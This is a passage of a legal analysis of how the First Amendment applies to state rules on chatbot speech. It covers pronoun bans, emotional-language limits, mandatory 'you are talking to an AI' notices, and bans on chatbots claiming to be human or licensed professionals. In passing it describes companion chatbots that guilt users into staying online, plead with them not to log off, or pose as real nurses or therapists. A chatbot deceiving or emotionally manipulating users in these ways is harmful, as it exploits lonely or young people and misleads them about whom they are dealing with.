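The operator would argue that the ban is content-based. The state would answer that the ban applies equally to tax advice and love poems, much like the rule on concert sound equipment that the Supreme Court upheld in *Ward*. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court struck down a town's strict limits on signs directing people to events such as church services, and held that a law is content-based if it targets speech for its "communicative content". In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), it held that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a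 sign to apply it. The second case helps the state, because having to read a chatbot's answer to enforce the ban would not by itself make the ban content-based.

But Austin's rule depended on location (whether a sign advertised something on the same premises), while the ban on "I" depends on what the word refers to. An official could measure the volume of a concert without knowing English, but he would have to understand the text to tell whether "I" meant the chatbot or a character in a story.

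The state's reasons for the ban create a further difficulty. Under *Reed*, even a rule that looks neutral is content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech. The state wants to ban "I" because it thinks the word suggests to users that somebody is there. If the word does suggest this, the state is targeting what the word conveys. The state could argue instead that "I" adds nothing to "I found three options", so nobody loses anything when it is removed, but then it would have little reason to ban the word.

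The ban also singles out one kind of speaker, since a human shop assistant could type "I found three options" to the same customer. Barthold notes that a law favoring some speakers over others triggers strict scrutiny when that preference reflects a preference about content. The state would reply that the word is accurate only when a human uses it, which is an argument under the law of deception. A court would probably find the ban content-based.

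The ban is less likely to favor a particular view of what AI is. A chatbot could comply while announcing "This system is conscious and suffers", but it would violate the ban by saying "I'm a computer program and have no feelings". The ban is therefore a poor way to promote the view that machines are mere tools. In *Olentangy*, by contrast, the forbidden pronoun nearly always expressed one side of the dispute. A challenger's best evidence of viewpoint discrimination would be legislators' statements, such as a declaration that nobody should be allowed to think of a machine as a person. A law that let chatbots deny having feelings but not claim them would be much closer to the policy in *Olentangy*.

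A content-based rule ordinarily faces strict scrutiny even if it takes no side. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) expects courts to apply that test to laws about the content of chatbot outputs and strike most of them down. His examples include restrictions on self-harm messages and requirements of political neutrality. A ban on "I" is harder to classify because the word is neither a topic nor a position. Justice Elena Kagan's concurring opinion suggests that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law might survive, according to *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, a conservative commentary in the Daily Signal. That reading would encourage a state defending a style rule, but only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar*.

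The state could claim an interest in preventing people from mistaking software for a human, or in keeping users from becoming dependent on it. Courts would probably accept that both interests are important in general, but the state would find it harder to connect them to the pronoun. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court faulted California for failing to show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors. A state would similarly need evidence that "I" itself causes confusion or dependence, apart from the effects of the chatbot's memory, warm tone and personal questions.

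The ban would also leave much of the problem unsolved. Mia, the companion persona, could keep her name, photograph and voice, and could legally write "Mia missed you" instead of "I missed you". In *Brown*, the Court also criticized California for restricting games but not other violent entertainment, because courts doubt that the government is really pursuing its stated aim when a law has such large gaps.

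A notice would restrict less speech than the ban. Under *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), a government facing strict scrutiny must prove that a plausible, less restrictive alternative would be ineffective. If the state worries that users will mistake an AI for a person, a clear statement that they are talking to an AI addresses that directly, though the ban would forbid the most natural wording, "I am an AI". If the concern is dependence, a notice may do little, because a person can know that Mia is software and still organize his evenings around her. But then the state would have to explain why it did not target the lines that foster dependence, such as pleas not to log off.

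The ban would therefore probably fail strict scrutiny. It might also fail intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the state to choose the least restrictive means. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a content-neutral Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried measures that burdened less speech. A ban on "I" would change millions of harmless answers about recipes and spreadsheets to reach a much smaller number of troubling conversations. A version limited to companion apps for children would be more likely to survive.

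### Opinions and emotional language

A narrow ban on opinions would forbid chatbots to present opinions as their own, so that "I think the second draft is stronger" becomes "The second draft is stronger". A broad ban would forbid opinions in any wording, so a chatbot couldn't tell a voter which of two housing plans would probably work better. Such advice is speech on a matter of public concern, which the Sixth Circuit majority placed at the heart of the First Amendment, and courts would almost certainly strike down the broad ban.

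The narrow ban does less damage but may defeat its own purpose. The state would probably justify it by arguing that users give a machine's opinion more weight than it deserves. But readers take "I think" as a sign that a claim is uncertain or open to dispute, and without the phrase a chatbot's opinion may sound like a fact. The state could require some other hedge, but a notice that answers may be wrong would serve the same interest without forbidding anything. The ban is neutral between opinions because it applies to praise and criticism alike, but it would still face strict scrutiny if a court found that it depended on what the chatbot expressed.

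*Cohen* helps an operator most when the government bans emotional language. "I'll miss you" and "This session has ended" both acknowledge that the user is leaving, but only the first has the emotive force that Harlan thought worth protecting. A court would probably call the ban content-based, since it depends on the feeling that a sentence expresses. The operator would have a harder time arguing viewpoint discrimination. The Court in *Tam* objected to a law that allowed praise and barred insults, and a ban on both affection and anger would not favor either.

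FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that courts have traditionally not let people sue over the mental effects of something they chose to read, watch or hear, even if the harm seemed foreseeable. It warns that governments will end up policing ideas if they can penalize emotional impact, and cites British prosecutions for speech that causes "alarm or distress". Its American examples, rap lyrics and televised reports of violence, are imperfect comparisons for Mia. She replies to one lonely man every night and remembers what upset him last week, while a broadcaster does not adjust the news to each viewer's weaknesses. FIRE also limits its argument to adults, while most of the new state rules on tone protect minors.

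The state also has a stronger interest in regulating emotional language than in regulating "I". A user who already knows that Mia is a program may still feel guilty about leaving her. A notice does not help that user, so the state can plausibly argue that it has to regulate the words themselves. But a general ban would also remove comfort. Discussing Utah's law on mental health chatbots, Barthold worries that special rules for emotional conversations will lead chatbots to refuse personal topics altogether. That would hurt a person who has nobody else to talk to that evening. Washington's rule against acting abandoned when a user wants to leave is easier to defend than a ban on emotional language, because it forbids a particular kind of pressure and still allows a chatbot to say "I'm sorry you had a bad day".

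### The best case for upholding such rules

A state defending a style rule should begin with the people the rule does not silence. The company's executives could still publish essays arguing that their chatbot is a person, and users could still call it "she" and say "I love you" to it. *Chiles* refers to the right of every "individual", and the style rule does not make any individual say something he disbelieves or keep quiet about something he believes. This distinguishes the rule from the Ohio students' case, but it does not answer users who claim a right to hear the chatbot's words.

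The state would then argue that the same information can still be given in other words. Besides Guerrero's opinion, it could cite *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), in which the Supreme Court allowed regulators to reprimand a radio station for broadcasting George Carlin's "Filthy Words" routine in the afternoon, when children might be listening. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a ban on indecent language mainly affects the form of serious communication, because few thoughts require such language. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with *Cohen*. Still, his reasoning applies better to a ban on "I" than to Carlin's routine, which was about the forbidden words and made no sense without them.

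These points support treating the pronoun rule as a regulation of manner, subject to intermediate scrutiny. The state would still have to explain why a word that carries so little information is worth banning. Its best answer is that "I" makes users trust a chatbot more because it sounds like a person, whether or not they believe it is one. If experiments supported this theory, the state would have a real interest, and users would lose little from the ban.

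A court that followed the *Olentangy* majority would not let a state ban "I" merely because the word quietly shapes what people think about machines. The majority quoted a 1985 opinion in which Judge Frank Easterbrook struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography. Easterbrook observed that "words and images act at the level of the subconscious" before they persuade anyone consciously, and he thought this power was a reason for the government not to control language. The majority applied his reasoning to pronouns. The state could answer that both opinions protected beliefs about sex and society, while a company that uses "I" to keep a child online longer has no belief at stake.

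A careful legislature would borrow the limits that helped California's nursing home law. Its law would cover operators that know they are dealing with children, require repeated conduct, and define the harm by what the operator does to a user over time. Under *Chiles*, a court might still treat this as a restriction on speech. But a law against repeatedly pressuring a child to stay in a conversation need not mention pronouns, and a judge can weigh its purpose.

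## When may the government make a chatbot say that it is a machine?

An operator that challenges a ban on a chatbot's saying "I" or expressing affection will usually argue that the state should have required a notice instead. But a required notice is compelled speech, which the operator may well challenge too. The dispute over whose speech a chatbot's output is matters less here, because somebody writes the notice word for word, and because the First Amendment limits what the government can make a company print even on a product that isn't speech, such as a cell phone.

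No court was known to have ruled on a chatbot notice as of early December 2026. But related cases indicate fairly clearly that a notice is easier to defend the closer it stays to a plain fact about the product.

### Flags, license plates and pregnancy clinics

The flag-salute case, *Barnette*, concerned a belief that the state wanted children to profess. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court extended the principle to a motto on a license plate. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, covered the words "Live Free or Die" and spent fifteen days in a New Hampshire jail after refusing to pay the fines. The Court held that the state could not turn his car into a "mobile billboard" for its message.

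The limits on compelled speech can apply even when the required statement is a fact, such as "You are talking to an AI." *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) concerned a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations they had passed on to charities. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down, reasoning that compelling someone to state a fact can burden speech as much as compelling an opinion, and that the state could publish the figures itself. In a footnote, however, the Court said that a state could still make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. This is probably the closest it has come to approving a chatbot notice, since both disclosures tell listeners what kind of speaker they are dealing with. The footnote was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts.

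*Hurley*, the Boston parade case, confirmed that speakers may also leave out "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid".

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned two notices that California required of pregnancy centers, most of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to post that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply the lenient Zauderer test because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Unlicensed centers had to state that they were unlicensed, a plain fact about the speaker much like "I am not a human". The Court rejected this notice too, because California had not shown that anyone was confused and because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as thirteen languages.

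In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. An operator will cite the case to show that charging money for speech does not reduce its protection, so Mia's monthly fee doesn't turn her conversation into advertising. The case is otherwise of limited use against a notice, because the designer objected to a message she believed was false, and few operators believe it is false to say that their chatbot is a machine.

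### The Zauderer test, element by element

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees, without mentioning court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission and called his interest in withholding such facts "minimal". As courts now apply the test, a required disclosure has to meet five conditions:

- It concerns commercial speech. In close cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive.
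- It is purely factual. A phone's radiation level is a fact, while a statement that the phone is a poor choice for children is a judgment.
- It is uncontroversial. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two other states, asks whether there is a "good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute" about the statement, and whether it is part of a live political or moral debate.
- It is reasonably related to a government interest. In *Zauderer* itself, that interest was preventing deception.
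- It is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The harm has to be more than hypothetical, and the disclosure must not crowd out what the speaker wants to say.

If a disclosure requirement for commercial speech fails this test, it may still survive intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The state must then show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts usually apply strict scrutiny.

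The first condition is the hardest for chatbot notices to meet, because they appear in conversations, not advertisements. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three positions that judges and litigants have taken. Under one, the broad view, *Zauderer* covers required disclosures about products generally. Courts have used it to uphold cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from, although neither corrected a misleading advertisement. Other courts treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and sometimes skip it by asking whether a law passes the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

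Under the narrow view, Zauderer covers only disclosures that correct deceptive advertisements. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for companies such as Meta, Snap and YouTube, argued for this view in a Colorado case. Sokhansanj and Arnold call it a minority position, but Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Supreme Court "should reconsider Zauderer", according to AEI.

A state could defend a chatbot notice even under something close to the narrow view. Zauderer's advertisement misled people by omission, and a companion app with a woman's name, a photograph and a typing indicator arguably does the same. But this argument applies only to products that might fool somebody, so it would not support requiring the same notice on a spreadsheet assistant called DataBot.

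### Training data: *xAI v. Bonta*

The most important pending case on AI disclosures concerns training data rather than a chatbot's words. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

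Extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal took a broad view of commercial speech. He reasoned that a disclosure can count as commercial speech without proposing a sale if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. A customer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data before relying on it for medical questions. xAI argued that California was really trying to influence its models' views. Bernal replied that nothing in the statute suggested this, and that the language about bias xAI had quoted came from a labor group that supported the bill.

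The judge's answer to the second question was less favorable to the state. He might have found the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case was too different from those about misleading advertisements for *Zauderer* to apply, so he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning later, but not that it was likely to win.

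The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Washington, Oregon and six other states. In its brief, it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported California, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. On November 18, the company asked the judges to reverse the ruling, and they had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). If the Ninth Circuit adopts Bernal's definition of commercial speech, chatbot notices in its territory will be much easier to defend. If it holds that a disclosure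 outside an advertisement is not commercial, even a requirement to say "You are talking to an AI" could face strict scrutiny.

The same court ruled on November 9 in a free-speech challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. This roughly fits a pattern that Sokhansanj and Arnold see in recent cases, in which judges seem more comfortable with disclosures about how a product works than with disclosures that imply it is harmful.

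### Labels on political satire: *Kohls v. Bonta*

California's AB 2839 prohibited certain deceptive AI-made or altered media about candidates and elections. It exempted satire only if the satirist labeled it as manipulated. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign ad, challenged the law with two other plaintiffs.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the plaintiffs. He held that a required label on noncommercial speech faces strict scrutiny even if the label is entirely true. In many videos the label would have filled the screen, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He added that the government cannot require even an accurate and uncontroversial disclosure if it is unduly burdensome.

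The injunction in *Kohls v. Bonta* bars California from enforcing the law against the three plaintiffs but does not mention anyone else. According to Pollard (2025), an earlier order in the case had left a disclosure rule for audio-only media in force. In his final ruling, Mendez decided that this rule could not stand on its own either.

### Health warnings on social media

NetChoice has sued four states over laws that make social media companies warn users about mental health. Only the Colorado case is known to have produced a ruling on the free-speech claim, and that ruling is preliminary.

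Colorado's law required platforms to show minors research-based information about how social media affects their brains and health. A platform could design its own system or use a pop-up that appeared after an hour's use in a day, or late at night, and then every thirty minutes. On November 6, 2025, Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado found that NetChoice, the plaintiff, was likely to win, and blocked the law until the case is decided (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

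Colorado had argued that the warnings were commercial because platforms trade a service for users' attention and data. Martínez disagreed because the warnings did not advertise anything, they concerned social media in general, and no platform had a business reason to show them. He also thought that they required companies to give an opinion on a matter of scientific and social concern. The constitutional problem was that companies had to speak at all, even though each could choose its own wording.

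Martínez therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people, but thought the state could deliver the message itself or encourage platforms to do so voluntarily. The state answered that a school lesson is no substitute for a warning at the moment of use. That answer is stronger than Martínez allowed, since a pop-up during late-night use reaches teenagers whom a school lesson may not. But he faulted the state for offering no evidence that a warning works better than a lesson.

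Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit and filed its opening brief on May 11, 2026. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado, so nearly every state government wants the power to require such warnings.

Minnesota's law goes further in one respect, because users of any age must acknowledge the warning before they can continue to their accounts. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged the law in April, before its start date of July 1. The group argued that the warnings are meant to "block, burden, and browbeat" users, according to MPR News (2026). In its August *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), the state compared the industry to tobacco companies, which also invoked the First Amendment against warning labels. The comparison helps explain the state's motive more than it supports its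 legal argument, because cigarettes are not speech and the evidence that they cause cancer is far stronger than the evidence on social media and mental health. The motion was the latest known step in the case.

*No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that NetChoice sued California in October 2026 over AB 56, which requires a similar warning. NetChoice sued New York on November 13. New York's warnings will appear unless a platform reasonably determines that a user is over 17 (*Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law ahead of January*, 2026). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the state's restrictions on chatbots for minors. The New York complaint relies on the Colorado ruling, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. As of early December, no ruling was known in either suit.

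### "You are talking to an AI"

This notice easily meets the middle conditions of the *Zauderer* test. It states a fact about the operator's own product that nobody seriously disputes. It also serves the interest in preventing consumer deception that *Zauderer* recognized, because a customer who thinks Mia is a woman in Ohio is not getting what she is paying for. Operators lose little by giving the notice, and many already do.

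The harder question is whether the notice concerns commercial speech. Under Martínez's approach, the notice refers to a particular product, but it isn't an advertisement, and an operator selling the illusion of companionship has a reason to leave it out. Under Bernal's approach, the notice qualifies because it tells customers what they are buying. A state could also cite the Fifth Circuit's 2024 decision on Texas health warnings for pornographic websites, which treated the warnings as commercial speech and compared the sites' landing pages to the entrance of a strip club. Mia's operator would answer that it sells conversation much as a publisher sells novels, and that a novel does not become commercial speech because it is sold.

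Even under strict scrutiny, the state would have a good argument that it did not have in Colorado, because the government has no obvious way to deliver this message itself. A health department can tell teenagers about the risks of social media, and it can run a campaign explaining that chatbots are machines. But it cannot tell a particular user that the "Mia" writing to him is a chatbot, because only the operator knows that.

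FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) objects that blanket notices cover ordinary, low-risk conversations in which nobody needs a warning. This objection has some force under *NIFLA*, where the state lost partly because it could not show that anyone was confused. It applies more to New York's rule for companions, which covers users who already know they are talking to a machine, than to Maine's rule or California's rule for adults, which require notice only if a reasonable person might be misled. A careful legislature would copy that condition, but a rule without it would probably still survive in court, because a sentence that takes two seconds to read is a small burden.

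### "May not be suitable for some minors"

SB 243's warning is harder to defend because "suitable" is a judgment. Two parents who know exactly what a chatbot does can disagree about whether it is suitable for their daughter. The warning also forces an operator that markets its chatbot as safe for teenagers to suggest that it might not be.

In its defense, the state would first point to the warning's cautious wording. The words "may" and "some" make the warning almost impossible to call false. After the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, few people would insist that companion chatbots suit every child. The state could add that *NIFLA* expressly left room for long-accepted health and safety warnings, and that SB 243 doesn't make anyone recite a theory about the developing brain.

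But a statement that is hard to disprove is not necessarily purely factual. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, has rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that scientific disagreement about the risks was enough to make those warnings controversial. The same court upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose the user to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. That notice referred to a published federal standard that readers could look up, but no comparable standard defines which minors a chatbot is suitable for.

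An operator would also quote Martínez, who objected to making companies give opinions about effects on children. California's warning is much shorter and vaguer than Colorado's, and a judge might find it too mild to count as an opinion. But its mildness also weakens the state's case, because a warning that could apply to many other products gives parents very little information. The outcome may depend on the xAI appeal. If the Ninth Circuit treats product disclosures as commercial speech, the warning has a fair chance of surviving even under *Central Hudson*. Under strict scrutiny it would probably fail, because California could publish the same advice itself.

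The state's rule would be easier to defend in court if it required operators to disclose facts instead of a judgment about whether a chatbot is suitable for children. For example, it could require them to disclose that the chatbot remembers personal conversations or can produce sexual content. Parents could then decide for themselves whether it was suitable.

### "This system has no feelings"

None of the enacted US laws described so far requires a chatbot to make this statement. New York's law comes closest, because it forbids outputs that deceive minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature". A legislature worried about users who feel guilty for leaving Mia might go further and require her operator to display a denial.

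Most people would probably accept the statement as true, but philosophers and scientists disagree about whether machines could have feelings, because they have no agreed test for consciousness even in animals. A being is conscious in this sense if it feels states such as pain, rather than only behaving as if it did. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer organized in the right way could have it. According to global workspace theory, a leading scientific account, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Software could in principle do something similar.

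Other researchers think feelings require a living body with needs of its own. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and a conventional digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that current language models were probably not conscious, but that there was a serious chance their successors would be within a decade.

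Asking a chatbot whether it has feelings does not settle the question, because its developer can train it to claim or deny them. A denial required by statute would be even weaker evidence, because it would appear whether or not it was true.

A disagreement among philosophers is not automatically a controversy in the legal sense, because under the Fifth Circuit's definition a court would first ask whether there is a good-faith scientific dispute. The operator could point to the competing theories, then argue that the statement is also part of a live moral debate, because people who think a machine might suffer also tend to think it matters how others treat it. Some users also hold religious views about which beings can have a soul or a mind. And an operator that was unsure would have to profess certainty, which again raises the issue in *Barnette*, where the Court denied that officials can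 prescribe "what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion.

The state could reasonably reply that someone disputes almost any fact, and that Zauderer would be useless if one dissenting professor could make a disclosure controversial. In the phone case, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged disagreement about the danger of radiation but upheld the notice because it did not make retailers take sides in a heated political fight. In the glyphosate case, California had relied on one international agency against the conclusions of most regulators. A state requiring a denial of feelings could say that the majority view supports it, at least for current systems. It could add that the denial protects customers from a costly mistake, since a man who believes that Mia suffers when he logs off may keep paying to spare her.

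That reply might be enough for a statement about the evidence, but it probably isn't enough for a flat denial. Most people who study the question do not consider it closed, even if a majority think it unlikely that chatbots have feelings. A better option would be to require a sentence such as "This is a computer program, and what it writes about feelings does not show that it has any." This would address the same mistake without taking a position on an unsolved problem. A state could also require operators to explain, more specifically, that the messages come from software trained on human writing. Because such wording is available, a flat denial would be unlikely to pass *Central Hudson*, let alone strict scrutiny.

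### How often, and where

A lawful disclosure requirement can become unlawful if it makes the chatbot repeat the disclosure too often. At the start of a conversation, "You are talking to an AI" resembles a label on a package. The user reads it once, before he has said anything, so it doesn't interrupt the conversation.

Repeating the notice adds to the burden without adding information. If a fifteen-year-old talks to Mia for just under four hours, New York's interval for companions produces two notices, Washington's hourly interval for minors produces four, and the thirty-minute interval in the federal GUARD Act would produce eight. The teenager presumably understood the first one. The state would have to argue that users gradually start treating the chatbot as a person even though they know it is a machine, and that reminders counteract this. Experiments could test whether reminders have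 that effect. Without such evidence, an operator could say that the later notices correct a confusion that no longer exists, which is close to the defect in *NIFLA*.

The three-hour interval will probably still survive a legal challenge, because few sessions last that long and one sentence every three hours is a small interruption. The thirty-minute interval is more vulnerable, especially when applied to adults using a chatbot at work. Nebraska and Connecticut let operators display a permanent label instead of repeating the notice. That option lightens the burden, but challengers in other states can cite it as an example of a less intrusive rule.

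A further problem with California's three-hour reminder for minors is that it must also tell them to take a break, which is advice and therefore not purely factual. A court could uphold the disclosure that the chatbot is a machine and strike down the advice, or accept both as too trivial to matter. A reminder that stated only how long the user had been talking would avoid this problem.

Notices are hardest to justify inside fiction. Suppose an adult has spent an evening in a story set in wartime London, with Mia playing a nurse, and the three-hour notice appears as she is reading a letter from the front. The user asked for the illusion and knows it is one. *Kohls* suggests that a true statement can still spoil the work it is attached to. The comparison is imperfect, because Kohls was making political satire for the public, which receives the strongest protection, and his label could cover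 the whole video, while a chat notice can be a gray line at the edge of the screen.

Whether a disclosure rule is lawful may depend on where the notice must appear. A court would probably allow a rule that required a banner outside the dialogue, because the banner would leave the story unchanged. A rule that made Mia, the fictional nurse, stop and announce that she was a language model would change the story, and both the operator and the user could object that the state was rewriting their scene. New York accepts a written notice, so the operator of a text app can keep it out of the fiction. A voice app may have no screen, in which case a spoken notice has to interrupt Mia. The least intrusive option may be a short sentence in a different voice, between scenes if the timing allows.

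## Can a persona, a claimed feeling or a professional title be banned as deception?

A state may consider a notice inadequate when its residents pay for the company of a fictional woman. Suppose Mia, the companion persona, tells a lonely man that she is a real nurse in Ohio. The state may want to punish the lie itself, as governments punish forged checks and fake cancer cures. But the First Amendment protects many lies, and a court would mostly consider what harm this one did him.

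### Which lies the government may punish

Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, told a public meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military, and a federal law made the claim a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. He accepted that government may punish lies that cause a legally recognized harm, such as perjury, defamation, and lies told to get money or a job. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other two justices in the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny and noted that some lies are useful, such as those that comfort the sick. In 2013, Congress passed a replacement law that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another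 tangible benefit.

The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, even when the speaker isn't selling anything. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who kept 85 cents of every dollar and had allegedly misled donors about how much would reach Vietnam veterans. But the Court stressed that the state would have to prove the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead. Knowledge and intent are hard to prove when a chatbot makes the statement, because nobody at the company sees its sentences in advance. Proof would be easier if the operator's system prompt told the model to insist that it was a real woman.

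A state has more freedom to regulate commercial speech, because *Central Hudson* lets it ban misleading advertisements outright. Under *In re R.M.J.* (1982), the state usually has to allow an advertisement that is only potentially misleading if it includes an explanation.

Consumer protection law is the most practical tool. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business, and every state has a similar statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, which makes this law much easier to apply to a chatbot than fraud law. But the lack of an intent requirement creates a constitutional problem if Mia's messages are not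 commercial speech, because proof of intent was one of the safeguards the Court relied on in *Madigan*.

### Chatbots that claim a license

A chatbot's false claim to be a licensed professional is the easiest deception to ban, because anyone can check a license in a public register and people act on the claim when they decide whether to see a doctor. According to Mondaq's *New York bill would create liability for chatbot proprietors offering professional advice*, the American Psychological Association warned the FTC that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, but programmed to reinforce a user's thinking, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others.

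California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies the state's existing bans on falsely using health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles. It also forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the system's advice. A chatbot called "Dr. Mia, your AI physician" could violate the first rule but would probably comply with the second, because its name identifies it as an AI. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that signed forty messages "Dr. Mia" could commit forty violations.

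The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis written for a July hearing, lists no known opponents of the bill and records a 79–0 Assembly vote. According to the analysis, existing law already prohibited false advertising and false claims to hold a qualification. Legislators wanted to make "crystal clear" that those laws applied to AI.

Tennessee's SB 1580 applies only to what developers and deployers "advertise or represent to the public". It carries a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to the law blog Healthcare Law Insights (2026). The wording clearly covers a billboard, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot telling one user that it is a psychologist. Nevada's AB 406, a 2025 law, avoids this uncertainty because it also prohibits programming a chatbot to present itself as a therapist, counselor or doctor.

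Tennessee's law also covers claims that an AI is "able to act as" a mental health professional, which are about ability rather than a license. If a clinical trial found that a chatbot relieved mild anxiety as well as a therapist did, the law might stop the chatbot's maker from truthfully advertising the result. The FTC has dealt with a claim of this kind by asking for evidence. DoNotPay had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalized the settlement in early 2025.

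Illinois regulates the therapy itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, enacted in August 2025, is meant to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems." The official summary in *HB1806* describes a ban on providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. A chatbot could say "I'm not a therapist" and still violate the ban by leading a user through a course of treatment, so the state can't defend the whole law as a rule against deception. Since *Chiles v. Salazar*, it would also have trouble arguing that therapeutic conversation is conduct rather than speech. However, a license requirement, unlike Colorado's ban, does not restrict what a therapist may say based on viewpoint.

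New York legislators considered both approaches in one bill, S7263. Its sponsor, Gonzalez, argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that the law should treat a chatbot that invents a medical license like a person who does so. But her original text made operators liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person may give. Oliver Roberts objected in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that this covered even a chatbot that said it was not a lawyer. He thought it would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, and proposed banning only false claims of a license or human review and misleading uses of protected titles.

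Legislators moved closer to his position on May 26, 2026, when they amended the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The amended text forbids operators to knowingly permit a chatbot to impersonate "an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be illegal for a human. Telling users that the chatbot isn't human is no defense. That is sensible, because "I'm an AI, and I'm licensed by the state of New York" is still false. An operator is not liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per day, and the amendment removed the private right to sue.

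The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists its return to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5 as the latest action and shows no vote by either full chamber. The legislature's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

The best-known First Amendment ruling on professional titles went against the state. Mats Järlström, who had an engineering degree from Sweden but no Oregon license, wrote to Oregon's engineering board about the timing of yellow lights and called himself an engineer. The board fined him $500. When he sued, the board conceded that it had violated his rights but defended the laws in general, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2018). Wilson (2019), writing for the law firm that represented Järlström, reports in *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light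 Timing Lawsuit* that the court struck down the restriction on the title "engineer" as "substantially overbroad".

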